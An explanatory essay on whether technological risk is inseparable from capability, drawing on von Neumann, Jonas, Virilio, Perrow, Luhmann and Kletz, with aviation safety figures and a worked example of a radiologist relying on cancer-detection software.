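# Whether technological risk is inseparable from capability, and when to accept automated advice

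## What do "capability", "risk" and "automated advice" mean here?

Technological risk is the possibility that making or using a technology will cause harm. The study of risk grew into a large field in the 1970s, when engineers quantified the danger from nuclear reactors, but people had long disputed whether danger comes with what a technology can do or arises only from what people do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* traces modern suspicion of machines to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that bans every machine because its people fear that steady improvement will produce a race of machines able to replace them. Butler's fictional lawmakers saw no way to keep the machines without the danger. The general form of their view is the *inseparability claim*, which holds that a technology's risk comes with its capability and that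 nobody can remove the risk while keeping the capability.

A related question is how much weight a person making a serious decision should give to a recommendation from software. For example, a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, may use software when checking scans for early signs of cancer. The software examines each scan first and flags some as suspicious, but she makes the diagnosis. Because the software has risks of its own, the question about advice is partly a question about technological risk, and some of the same terms are needed for both.

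### Capability, hazard and risk

A *capability* is what a technology enables someone, or the technology itself, to bring about. It differs from a purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on technology, an object does not count as a knife just because its maker meant it for cutting; people must also be able to cut with it reasonably well. Similarly, inventors have designed many devices to be perpetual motion machines, but none has been capable of perpetual motion. A technology can also do things its maker did not intend, as when a bread knife cuts a hand.

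A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, whether or not the harm is likely. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, explain the difference between hazard and risk with an ocean. The ocean is a hazard. Someone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, and someone who crosses it in the liner Queen Elizabeth runs a small one, because the ship is a safeguard. They write the relation as a fraction:

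risk = hazard / safeguards

This captures their view that adding safeguards reduces risk but never eliminates it, though nobody would use it for actual calculations. They also count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about the hole in the road around the corner is in less danger than one who doesn't.

Lees (1982), in *Quantitative Assessment and Reliability Engineering of Major Hazard Plants*, reported that industry had mixed success in winning public acceptance for dangerous plants by showing that a very large hazard can carry a very small risk. More recently, some writers have conflated capability with hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), takes its definition of hazard from safety engineering and observes that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on hazardous capabilities, such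 as those that bear on chemical or biological weapons. That focus may be a sensible way to find dangers, but defining the hazard as the capability would settle the inseparability question in advance, because nobody could then eliminate the hazard and keep the capability.

*Risk* is possible harm, weighed by how likely and how severe it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical senses of the word, and the standard one in many disciplines is a product, probability times severity. Suppose that someone must either expose one person to a 0.9 probability of death or expose each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. Counting each death as 1, the products are:

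- one person: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 expected deaths
- a hundred people: 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1 expected death

By this measure the first option carries less risk, so anyone who wants to minimise expected deaths has to choose it, although it leaves one person almost certain to die. Many people would rather spread the danger because they care about who bears the harm, which the product doesn't measure. The product also leaves out consent, so it is the same for a climber who chooses a dangerous route and for a neighbour on whom somebody else imposes an equal danger. Nor does it include intention. Throwing a brick down on a person differs morally from throwing one off a roof without checking who is below, and the difference is hard to express as a probability.

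Kaplan and Garrick object to multiplying probability by consequence for another reason. A rare catastrophe and a frequent minor accident can produce the same number, and they think it misleading to call those the same risk. They prefer to speak of probability *and* consequence, and define risk as the full list of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Paté-Cornell (2025) still takes this approach in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describing a risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes instead of a single number. "Weighed by" in the definition above therefore does not have to mean "multiplied by".

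Writers also disagree about whether risk lies in the world or in the observer. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that it is relative to the observer. They recall a man in Los Angeles whose mailbox held a rattlesnake that other people had put there. He would have said it was safe to reach inside, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk draws nearly the opposite lesson from a harmless grass snake. A person may be unsure whether the snake is poisonous, but in ordinary speech there is no risk of poisoning, because it has no poison. The two examples are consistent if the hazard is a fact about the snake and the probability depends on what somebody knows. Similarly, how often the radiologist's software misses a tumour is a fact about the software and the scans, but the risk she believes she is taking depends on what she has been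 told about it.

### Three readings of the inseparability claim

People who call risk inseparable from capability may mean quite different things, and evidence against one reading can leave another untouched.

On the *conceptual* reading, a power to do something includes a power to do it wrongly. Someone who can cut can cut the wrong thing, and software that can flag a scan can flag the wrong scan. This is a claim about what having a power amounts to, so accident statistics are irrelevant to it. A single case of a power that nobody could exercise wrongly would count against it. Such cases are easy to make up by definition ("the power to cut only what one should cut") but much harder to find among actual tools. The conceptual reading shows only that a capability brings a hazard, meaning a possible source of harm, and leaves open whether the harm is likely or serious.

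On the *causal* reading, greater capability in fact brings greater risk. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article about the second International AI Safety Report, says that the scientists believe significant gains in performance amplify potential risks. ASIS International quotes a more guarded passage from the same report, which says that advances in capability "may pose further risks that have not yet materialized". That "may" is too weak to support the causal reading, which is false wherever capability grows and risk stays level or falls. The ocean crossing looks like such a case, since the liner is far more capable than the rowboat and its passengers are safer. A defender could fairly answer that a sinking liner drowns hundreds of people and a sinking rowboat only a few, but this changes the unit from the passenger to the voyage. Anyone who asserts the causal reading has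 to specify the unit and whether the safeguards stay the same as capability grows.

On the *practical* reading, nobody can remove the risk and keep the benefit. If "remove" means reducing the risk to nothing, this is true of nearly everything and not very interesting, since no technology is absolutely safe. The version worth arguing about is that people cannot reduce the risk to a level they would accept without giving up what they wanted the technology for. A working example of what safety engineers call *inherent safety*, which means eliminating a hazard rather than protecting against it, counts against this version. A factory that replaces a flammable material with a non-flammable one, and makes the same product as well as before, has removed a fire hazard and kept the benefit. This refutes the practical reading for that factory, but not for fuel, which is useful because it burns.

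A person can accept one of these readings and reject the others. Every knife can cut a hand, but that does not mean sharper knives injure more cooks. Many cooks believe blunt knives injure more, because they slip. Even if sharper knives did injure more cooks, a better handle might prevent the extra injuries.

The *value-neutrality thesis* is the claim that technical artefacts contain no values and that only their uses are good or bad. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends it by arguing that artefacts are dead matter with nothing in them that could bear a value, though most philosophers of technology disagree with him. Even if the thesis is true, risk may still be inseparable from capability, because inseparability concerns whether harm can be prevented without unacceptable sacrifice, not where values are found. Someone who accepts the thesis can consistently believe that nobody will ever make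 a useful knife that cannot wound. Someone who rejects it may see a concern for safety built into the guard on a circular saw, and take the same guard as evidence that risk can be separated from capability.

### Automated advice

*Automated advice* is a machine's prediction, classification or recommendation, which a person may follow or not. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, describes the usual setup for studying it, the judge-advisor system, in which the machine advises and a person acts as judge. In the radiologist's case, the advice is the flag on a scan. A missing flag is also advice, and is probably easier to follow without noticing.

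She can *accept*, *question* or *override* a flag. Accepting the advice means deciding as it recommends. Questioning it means seeking more evidence before deciding, for example by comparing the scan with last year's or asking a colleague to look. Overriding it means deciding against it after receiving it. If she questions the advice, she must still decide eventually whether to treat the scan as suspicious, and the delay prolongs a worried patient's wait and holds up other patients' scans.

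Raees and Papangelis use *over-reliance* for accepting wrong advice and *under-reliance* for rejecting right advice. *Appropriate reliance* means telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. They do not count going along with everything an accurate system recommends as appropriate reliance, even if the results are good, because it is mere compliance. They also warn that agreeing with a system does not prove reliance on it. If a radiologist and the software both call a scan suspicious, she may have followed the software's flag or seen the shadow herself.

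A machine gives advice when a person decides what to do with its output before the output has any effect. A car's airbag acts by itself, because it inflates without waiting for the driver to decide. The distinction has become more pressing with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies the ability to act directly on their surroundings as what separates agents from earlier generative models. Some arrangements fall in between. Suppose the hospital's software filed every unflagged scan as healthy, and the radiologist could reopen any file. She could overrule the software, but it would be acting rather than advising on most scans, because she would make no decision about them.

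An invented example shows where the questions about risk and advice meet. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 scans show a cancer. The radiologist working alone finds 80 of them, and the software flags 90 of them. Assume also that the software's misses are independent of hers, so that she would find 80 per cent of the cancers it misses.

| What she does | Cancers missed |
|---|---|
| Ignores the software | 20 |
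| Accepts every flag and never looks at an unflagged scan | 10 |
| Reads every scan as carefully as before, and treats as suspicious whatever she or the software picks out | 2 |

Ignoring the software is a risk, because she would miss 18 cancers that she could have caught with its help. Relying on it entirely is better, but it creates a new way to fail. She would miss all ten cancers without a flag, eight of which she would have found if she had looked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, engineers similarly learned from the Titanic that better construction of the early barriers doesn't help much if it leads people to neglect the later ones, in that case the lifeboats.

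The last row of the table is optimistic because a faint tumour may well escape both the radiologist and the software, in which case more than two cancers go undetected. Engineers meet the same problem with safety valves. Three valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, are more likely than one in a billion to fail together, because a single fire can destroy all of them. The table also omits false alarms, which send healthy people for further tests. A radiologist who acts on every flag will send more healthy people for tests.

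The better the software is, the more tempted she is to stop looking. If it missed half the tumours, she would have little reason to trust an unflagged scan. She misses those eight cancers because the software is good, but she still misses fewer in total than she did without it. Whether this counts for or against the causal reading depends on whether "risk" means the eight cancers or the total number she misses.

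## Why would risk come with capability rather than from misuse or bad luck?

A mathematician, a philosopher, a cultural theorist and a sociologist have each argued that technology would still cause some harm even if nobody misused it and nothing highly unusual happened. When a machine harms somebody, people tend to blame a person, such as a drunk driver, or chance, such as a bolt snapping. If that explained every case, careful users and a little luck would be enough to make any technology safe, and the claim that risk is inseparable from capability would be false. The four arguments do not all support the same reading of that claim.

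### Useful techniques lie close to harmful ones

In *Can We Survive Technology?* (Fortune, June 1955), John von Neumann wrote that the world was entering a crisis caused by a shortage of room, not by accidents or human errors. He was a mathematician who had contributed to the hydrogen bomb and sat on the United States Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that faster machines seldom let people do the same thing in less time, because human habits and reaction times set the pace. People did bigger things in the same time instead, so each improvement affected a larger area. From the middle of the eighteenth century until the early twentieth, industry could relieve the strain by expanding into new territory. By 1955 the affected area was approaching the size of the earth.

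The obvious remedy is to keep the useful techniques and forbid the dangerous ones. Von Neumann called this a pseudosolution, and his reasons form an argument:

1. The techniques that create the danger are themselves useful, or closely related to useful ones.
2. The parts of science and technology depend on one another so heavily that nobody can keep the useful and the harmful apart for long.
3. Whoever breaks a ban may gain a military advantage, so only a worldwide authority could enforce one, and a world able to create that authority would already have solved its international problems.
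4. Therefore nobody can remove the danger by forbidding particular technologies, short of stopping technological progress altogether.

His evidence for the second premise was the experience of official secrecy. Governments had worked hard to separate military science from open science, but secrets lasted perhaps five years. A lead of a few years is valuable to an army, but a separation meant to provide safety has to last. He also gave the example of weather. Spreading a thin layer of coloured matter on an ice field would make it absorb more sunlight and melt, at a cost he compared to building a railway system. Anyone who knew enough to improve a climate this way would also know how to ruin an enemy's. The most important reason, he thought, was that prohibiting invention goes against the whole outlook of the industrial age.

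This argument supports the practical reading, on which nobody can remove the risk and keep the benefit. Von Neumann's summary, "Its danger is intrinsic", sounds stronger, but he attributes the danger to two things outside the technology, the size of the earth and the way people have divided it into states. The same bombs would threaten fewer people if states gave up war, and he thought abolishing war would be a much better solution than banning inventions. He also accepted the value-neutrality thesis, holding that technology serves any purpose equally well, alongside a form of the inseparability claim.

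The second premise is too strong as he stated it. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators until chemists found that they destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to phase them out, although no world government existed to enforce the ban, and refrigerators went on working with other gases. This was easier than the cases he had in mind because industry could find substitutes and a country that cheated would gain no military advantage. Uranium fits his argument much better. The centrifuges that enrich it for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and a government can have a strong motive to do so in secret. His argument therefore works for some technologies, but a reader has to check its premises for each one.

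Von Neumann also wrote that the more useful these techniques could be, the more destabilising their effects could be. He offered little support for this claim, which is a version of the causal reading. Some of the usefulness was also speculative. He thought energy might be as free as air within a few decades, which has not happened, though he warned that most first guesses about technological change are wrong.

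### Harm from ordinary, successful use

A defender of the misuse view could reply that war is the real trouble in all this, and war is a misuse if anything is. Hans Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, a lecture that the journal Social Research printed the following year, considered harm of which this could not be said. Jonas, a philosopher, began with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. Men plough the earth year after year and she is never weary; they fish the sea and it stays full. As long as people believed that, they could judge an action by its near effects. Nobody held a man responsible for what a well-meant and well-performed act led to long afterwards. Jonas thought that modern technology had made this way of judging inadequate:

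1. The effects of modern technology reach far in space and time, are often irreversible, and add to one another.
2. People who possess a technological power go on using it, and their success encourages them to use it more.
3. Their ability to predict the effects lags behind their ability to produce them.
4. Therefore uses that everyone considers proper, and that work as intended, can add up to serious harm which nobody foresaw.

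Von Neumann's essay contains a clear example, although he mentioned it only to show that people might learn to control the climate. He noted that burning coal and oil had released carbon dioxide, more than half of it within the last generation, and that this might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Every furnace that contributed may have worked perfectly. CFCs are an even better example. Manufacturers adopted them because, unlike several earlier refrigerants, they were neither flammable nor very poisonous, so they looked inherently safe. They worked as intended in millions of kitchens, and this normal use damaged the ozone layer.

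Jonas went further and suggested that a benefit could itself be the harm. He imagined that biologists had learned to postpone death. People would then have to have fewer children to keep the population from growing without limit, and the proportion of young people would fall. In a country with a steady population of 80 million where everyone lives to exactly 80, a million people are born each year and a quarter of the population is under 20. If everyone lived to 160 and the population stayed the same, there would be half a million births a year, and only one person in eight would be under 20. Jonas valued the young for seeing the world with new eyes, and he thought a world with few of them might be worse for everyone, including the old. He said he was not making a prediction. The example will not persuade someone who would gladly accept fewer children in exchange for another 80 years, but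 it shows how a technology might do harm without side effects, malfunction or malice.

The argument mainly supports the causal reading, because the harm grows with the scale on which people use a power. Much depends on the second premise. Jonas wrote of powers "whose exercise is given with their existence". In a later essay, *Technology as a Subject for Ethics* (1982), he explained that he thought a society's relation to its technology was more like breathing than speaking, because someone able to speak can stay silent, but someone able to breathe has to breathe. *A Filosofia da Tecnologia em Hans Jonas* (Lopes, 2025), a Portuguese-language study, traces this idea to his view of modern science. Scientists learn about nature by experiment, which means changing it, so for Jonas practical application belongs to science from the start.

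Jonas's claim that people can no more decline to use a power than stop breathing is exaggerated as a description of all technology. Several states have kept nuclear weapons for decades without exploding one in war, though they have tested them and threatened to use them. Jonas also asked for restraint, which would be pointless if people could not decline to use a power. His claim is easier to defend if he meant that having a power creates pressure to use it, which people can resist with difficulty. A society that heats its homes with coal can stop, but it needs time to switch to another source of heat.

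Another weakness is that good effects accumulate as well. A huge number of ordinary vaccinations eradicated smallpox, a lasting result that almost everyone is glad of. Cumulative and permanent effects raise the stakes, but they can be good or bad. Jonas answered that forgoing a benefit is a less serious mistake than causing a catastrophe. People can still have most of the benefits later, whereas nobody can restore the conditions for human life after destroying them. He therefore proposed the rule "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". This justifies caution about technologies that might plausibly do such damage, but it gives no reason to expect cumulative harm from a better refrigerator. The people who introduced CFCs would have had no reason to think the rule applied to them.

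### A new machine makes a new accident possible

The French theorist Paul Virilio put the inseparability claim in its most quotable form. Virilio, in *The Museum of Accidents*, written in 1986 for the opening of a science museum at La Villette in Paris, argued that whoever invented the ship also invented the shipwreck. The locomotive likewise brought the derailment, and electricity brought electrocution. He complained that science museums polish the old steam engines and hide the failures, and he wanted a museum that would exhibit accidents. His reasoning is short:

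1. Every machine can fail in ways that were impossible before it existed.
2. Nobody can build a machine that cannot fail.
3. Therefore anyone who acquires a machine acquires a particular danger with it.

This supports the conceptual reading, on which a power to do something includes a power to do it wrongly. Virilio did not argue for the second premise, but few engineers would dispute it. Little follows from the conclusion, though, because it would be true whether every other ship sank or one sank in ten million voyages. It also leaves out the harm ships prevent, such as starvation in a port whose harvest has failed. Deciding whether to build ships requires knowing how often they sink, how many people drown, and what would happen without them.

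Virilio did make one remark about frequency. He called the accident improbable and yet inevitable. That sounds like a contradiction but need not be one. Let *p* be the chance of disaster on a single voyage, and suppose that it stays the same and that voyages are independent. The chance of at least one disaster in *n* voyages is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the chance *p* of an accident on each voyage is one in a million, the chance of at least one accident is about 63 per cent after a million voyages and 95 per cent after three million. It approaches certainty as the voyages continue, although each one remains very safe. This assumes that *p* stays the same. If a machine instead has a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster in its first year, and engineers halve the chance every year after that, the yearly chances are 1/100, 1/200, 1/400 and so on. They add up to less than 2/100 however long the machine runs,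 so the disaster will probably never happen. Whether an accident is inevitable therefore depends on how quickly people learn to prevent it, and doesn't follow from the idea of a ship alone.

Virilio thought that people learn from accidents. In a later interview, quoted in Featherstone's *Speed and Violence*, he said that railway engineers responded to a series of train crashes with the block system, which admits only one train at a time to each section of track. He also said that the distress call SOS followed the sinking of the Titanic. This is wrong, since the Titanic's own radio operators sent it, but the disaster did lead ships to keep a continuous radio watch. He blamed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on complacency at NASA. If complacency was to blame, a more careful agency might have prevented that accident, even if the inventors of the shuttle also invented the shuttle disaster.

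### Is the conceptual reading trivial?

These gaps lead to a common complaint that the conceptual reading is true but trivial. It applies to a spoon as much as to a reactor, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. But an obvious point can still be worth repeating to people who act as if it were false. In Dumoucel's Vice interview *Paul Virilio*, Virilio called the point obvious and said that having to repeat it showed how far propaganda for progress had misled people. Real Life's *Inventing the Shipwreck* similarly argues that public discussion of new technology dwells on what will happen if everything goes right and gives much less attention to how it might go wrong.

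A better defence is that specific instances of the general statement are often informative, even though the statement itself is trivial. Everyone knows that a ship can fail, but it is useful for a ferry designer to know that a ship can capsize when water runs freely across a car deck, which the designer would not have thought of by considering rafts. Asking what new accident a machine makes possible is a way of finding hazards, and answering Kaplan and Garrick's question "what can go wrong?" takes the same work.

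The complaint is fully justified when someone uses the obvious claim to support a doubtful one. In the same interview, Virilio went from talking about planes that crash to saying that the faster you go, the more risks you take, and gave the example of driving his Jaguar at over 200 kilometres an hour. Other things being equal, this is true of his Jaguar, but as a general law it is a causal claim that needs evidence about fast and slow machines in actual use, with their different safeguards.

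On the conceptual reading, even protective devices such as dikes and vaccines bring risk with them, because a device that reduces one risk can introduce another. They look like counterexamples to the inseparability claim only because their capability is itself the reduction of a risk. A dike can burst, and a sudden breach may be deadlier than slowly rising water. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, and in very rare cases it causes the paralysis it is meant to prevent. A vaccine made from killed virus avoids this, provided that all the virus is dead. In 1955 an American manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, sold batches that still contained live virus, and children caught polio from them.

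The causal reading is much less convincing here. The polio vaccines have prevented far more paralysis than they have caused, and a more effective vaccine prevents more still, so greater capability has gone with lower total risk. Dikes are less straightforward, because people build houses on land they believe is safe. Suppose a river floods a village every ten years and does a million euros' worth of damage each time, an average loss of 100,000 euros a year. A dike that lets through only one flood in a hundred years reduces this to 10,000 euros. If the village then grows until a flood would cost five million, the average loss rises to 50,000 euros, still half of what it was. Once a flood would cost more than ten million, the villagers lose more on average than they did before the dike. Even then they may be better off, since they have had the use of the land in the meantime. Whether the dike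 has increased the risk depends on how much people build behind it, which the villagers could limit.

### Why some systems may be bound to have accidents

Unlike Virilio's argument, Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) gives a reason to expect serious accidents in some kinds of system and not in others. Perrow, an American sociologist, developed this reasoning after studying the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

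The station's reactor used two loops of water. Water in the first loop ran through the hot core, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling, and heated the second loop, where steam drove a turbine. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the second loop stopped. Emergency pumps started as designed, but no water got through because maintenance workers had left valves closed on both emergency lines. A repair tag hid one of the indicator lights that would have shown this. The first loop could no longer shed its heat, so its temperature and pressure rose and a relief valve opened. The reactor shut itself down. The relief valve should have closed after about ten seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

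The operators did not know that the valve was leaking. A light on their panel had gone out, which they took to mean that the valve was shut, but it meant only that the valve had received the signal to shut. They had no gauge that measured the water around the core, so they relied on the level in a connected tank. That level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the loop was pushing water into the tank. They had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so when emergency pumps began to force more water into the loop, they cut the flow back. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak. About half of the core melted, though only a little radioactive material escaped from the station.

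Many people blamed the operators. Perrow thought they had acted reasonably on what their instruments showed, and that their decision looked like an error only in hindsight. He attributed the accident to two features of the plant.

*Interactive complexity* means that parts of a system can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that the people in charge cannot see or cannot quickly understand. At Three Mile Island, for example, a leak made a water gauge rise. The opposite is a linear system such as an assembly line, where a breakdown at one station holds up the next and everyone can see why.

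*Tight coupling* means there is no slack between the parts of a system, so trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can intervene. Workers can stop an assembly line while a mechanic repairs it, but a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown. Operators have to cool it without interruption, and few substitutes for the proper equipment will work.

Perrow regarded the two features as separate. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a muddle in one department can wait until next week. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. He worried about systems that have both, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

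1. Small failures of parts, procedures and people will always occur.
2. In an interactively complex system, some of them will combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand in time.
3. In a tightly coupled system, such a combination will spread before anyone can stop it.
4. Additional safety devices bring additional parts and interactions, so they cannot remove the problem.
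5. Therefore a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident.

Counting shows why the second and fourth premises are plausible. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs and nearly four million groups of four. Most of these groups could never cause trouble, but no designer can examine them all. At Three Mile Island, at least four things went wrong together: the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light. Ten more safety devices would add 1,045 pairs. Perrow also thought that the two features require opposite kinds of management. Operators who face something unforeseen need freedom to work out a response, but a tightly coupled system leaves no time for that, so they need to follow drilled instructions from above. He doubted that any organisation could do both well, although researchers who study unusually reliable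 organisations have disputed this.

Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable rather than frequent. He pointed out that it is normal for people to die, although each person dies only once. His argument therefore doesn't give an accident rate, and an accident that is due "sooner or later" might not happen before the plant closes. The argument does identify the types of system in which to expect accidents, but he sorted systems into those types by judgement rather than measurement. Investigators nearly always find some unexpected interaction after an accident, so it is tempting to call a system complex because it failed.

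Three Mile Island is also a weaker example than it seems. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water, but they noticed the open valve in time. Engineers at the firm that had supplied both reactors saw the danger and urged the company to warn its other customers, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident. The most damaging part of the sequence was therefore foreseeable, and better communication might well have prevented this accident. Perrow could reply that some other combination of failures would have occurred eventually, and that lost warnings are among the small failures in his first premise.

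Perrow's argument supports the causal reading for a limited class of systems. He attributes the risk to how a system's parts are connected rather than to what the system can do. A nuclear plant, a dam and a field of wind turbines all produce electricity, but they differ greatly in complexity and coupling. The argument supports the practical reading only where the benefit depends on the dangerous arrangement, so that loosening or simplifying the system would remove the benefit. Accordingly, he recommended abandoning nuclear power, because he thought other sources could replace it, and keeping chemical plants and air travel while making them safer.

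### Declining to use a capability is also a decision

Recommending that people give up a technology means recommending that they accept whatever happens without it. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between danger and risk makes this explicit. As Iguchi summarises it in *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, a possible loss is a *danger* if people attribute it to something outside themselves, such as nature, God or other people, and a *risk* if they attribute it to a decision. Kaplan and Garrick use "risk" more broadly, so that an earthquake nobody could do anything about would also count.

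Luhmann's own example was the umbrella. Before anyone had umbrellas, getting wet was a danger. Now that people can carry one, getting wet is a risk they take by leaving it at home, and if they bring it, they risk losing it. They can't avoid choosing between the two. The same happened with measles when a vaccine became available in the 1960s. Parents who could previously only hope their child would escape the disease now had to choose whether to vaccinate, and if they refused and the child caught measles, their choice was partly the cause.

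In this sense every new capability does bring risk, even one that never fails, because it turns some dangers into risks. But that changes who is held responsible for a loss, and the losses may become much rarer at the same time, as deaths from measles did. Luhmann's distinction therefore does not support the causal reading. It does correct a mistake that the shipwreck argument encourages, that of comparing a technology's accidents with a world in which nothing bad happens. A government that closes its nuclear plants and burns more coal has to count deaths from coal smoke as a result of its decision. This does not oblige anyone to use every capability they have. The government might count those deaths and still prefer them to a small chance of a much larger disaster.

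Whether a loss is a risk or a danger also depends on one's point of view, which Iguchi uses to explain the dispute over responsibility for the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. Those who make a decision see the possible loss as a risk they are running, while people who would be affected but had no part in the decision see a danger that others have imposed on them. If the radiologist from the earlier example decides to work without the software, the 18 cancers she misses but could have caught with its help are a risk she has taken, but a danger for the patients, who had no say.

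## Can the risk be cut while the capability is kept?

Flying has become safer as airlines have carried more people, so greater capability does not always bring greater risk. According to World Bank figures, airlines carried about 310 million passengers on fewer than 10 million flights in 1970, and about 4.5 billion on nearly 40 million flights in 2019. The Aviation Safety Network, which keeps an accident database, puts the rate of fatal airliner accidents at 6.35 per million flights in 1970 and 0.51 in 2019. The yearly number of fatal accidents therefore fell from about 60 to about 20 while the number of flights quadrupled. For 2024, the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization counted ten fatal accidents in roughly 37 million scheduled departures, or about 0.27 per million. It uses a narrower definition, so this rate is not strictly comparable with the 1970 and 2019 rates.

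Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), calculated a passenger's risk of death each time he or she boards a plane:

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk per flight fell, the risk per passenger fell about 39-fold, and total deaths fell too, so the choice of unit doesn't change the conclusion. The first row implies almost 900 deaths a year at 1970 traffic, and the last row implies about 330 a year at 2019 traffic.

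A defender of the causal reading can answer that airlines also acquired radar control, flight simulators, devices that warn pilots of high ground, and investigators who publish the cause of each crash. Without these safeguards, more capable aircraft might have killed more people. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, fits this weaker claim. It flew much higher than its predecessors, so it needed a pressurised cabin, and repeated pressurisation cracked the metal. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954. But the jet engine counts against the claim, because it was more powerful than the large piston engines it replaced and failed less often. Some improvements in capability therefore also improve safety without an added safeguard.

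### Can organisations run dangerous systems safely?

Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled systems, and he doubted that any organisation could give such systems both the central control and the freedom to improvise that they need. From the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that seemed to provide both. They observed air traffic control centres, an electricity company with a nuclear plant, and two of the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers.

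In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini found that these organisations switch between central control and improvisation. In quiet periods a carrier runs by rank and written procedure. When planes are landing about a minute apart, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and a junior sailor who sees something wrong on the deck can stop a landing. For certain emergencies the crew has a third pattern, a set of rehearsed roles. The organisations also paid for spare people and equipment, trained constantly, and rewarded those who admitted mistakes. Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm later described a sailor who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day his superiors commended him in a ceremony.

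This is good evidence that Perrow's management dilemma can be solved in some places. It doesn't show how often, because the Berkeley group picked organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed. A carrier crew can also practise by doing the real thing thousands of times, which is impossible for a reactor meltdown or a nuclear war.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, therefore turned to the control of American nuclear weapons, where the high-reliability researchers should have expected their theory to hold up. The military had money, discipline and every reason to avoid an accident. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he described a long series of near misses, many of them during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set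 off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error meant that the alarm that sounded was instead the order for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they believed war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

In this case the danger came from a safety device, as one would expect from Perrow's argument. Sagan also found that military units had often hidden such incidents or explained them away, which undermines the idea that organisations reliably learn from error. One could reply that the system had enough slack for a man in a car to correct the error, and that no accidental war happened.

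The absence of an accidental nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of one had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through 75 years without one would be 0.99⁷⁵, or about 47 per cent. Even at 4 per cent a year, it would be about 5 per cent. Airliners make tens of millions of flights a year, so their accident rate can be measured. The causal reading is false for airliners, but the accident record for nuclear weapons is too short to show whether it is true of them.

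### Removing the hazard instead of guarding it

All the safeguards described so far leave the hazard in place and try to contain it. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, thought that engineers turned to such safeguards too quickly. In June 1974 a temporary pipe gave way at a plant in Flixborough, England, releasing a cloud of vapour that exploded and killed 28 people. The plant held so much flammable liquid because only a small part of it reacted on each pass, and the rest had to be sent through again. A reaction that converted more of the liquid on each pass would have needed far less of it for the same output. Kletz gave a lecture on this idea in 1977, titled *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*.

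Kletz and later writers on inherently safer design recommended four main strategies: use less of the dangerous material, replace it with something safer, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant so that less can go wrong. One of his examples is nitroglycerine. Factories used to make it in vessels that held about a tonne, and a worker watched the temperature because overheating could blow up the building. Later plants made it continuously, at a similar rate, in a vessel that held about a kilogram. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. The gas, methyl isocyanate, was an intermediate rather than a raw material or the product, and the factory stored tonnes of it for convenience. Kletz pointed out that a factory can make such a substance and use it up at once.

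When the hazard is incidental to what people want, these cases refute the practical reading that nobody can remove the risk and keep the benefit. The gas stored at Bhopal, for example, did not itself help farmers grow crops. Nitroglycerine is a harder case because miners buy it to explode. Yet in the 1860s Alfred Nobel partly separated the risk from the benefit by soaking the liquid into a porous earth. He sold the result as dynamite, which still broke rock but was much less likely to explode when dropped. Accidents became rarer, but the explosive was no less useful to someone who wanted to hurt people. Dynamite was easier to carry than a flask of nitroglycerine, and by the 1880s bombers in several countries were using it. A measure that reduces accidents can therefore leave deliberate misuse unaffected or make it easier.

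### A lower accident rate and a larger worst case

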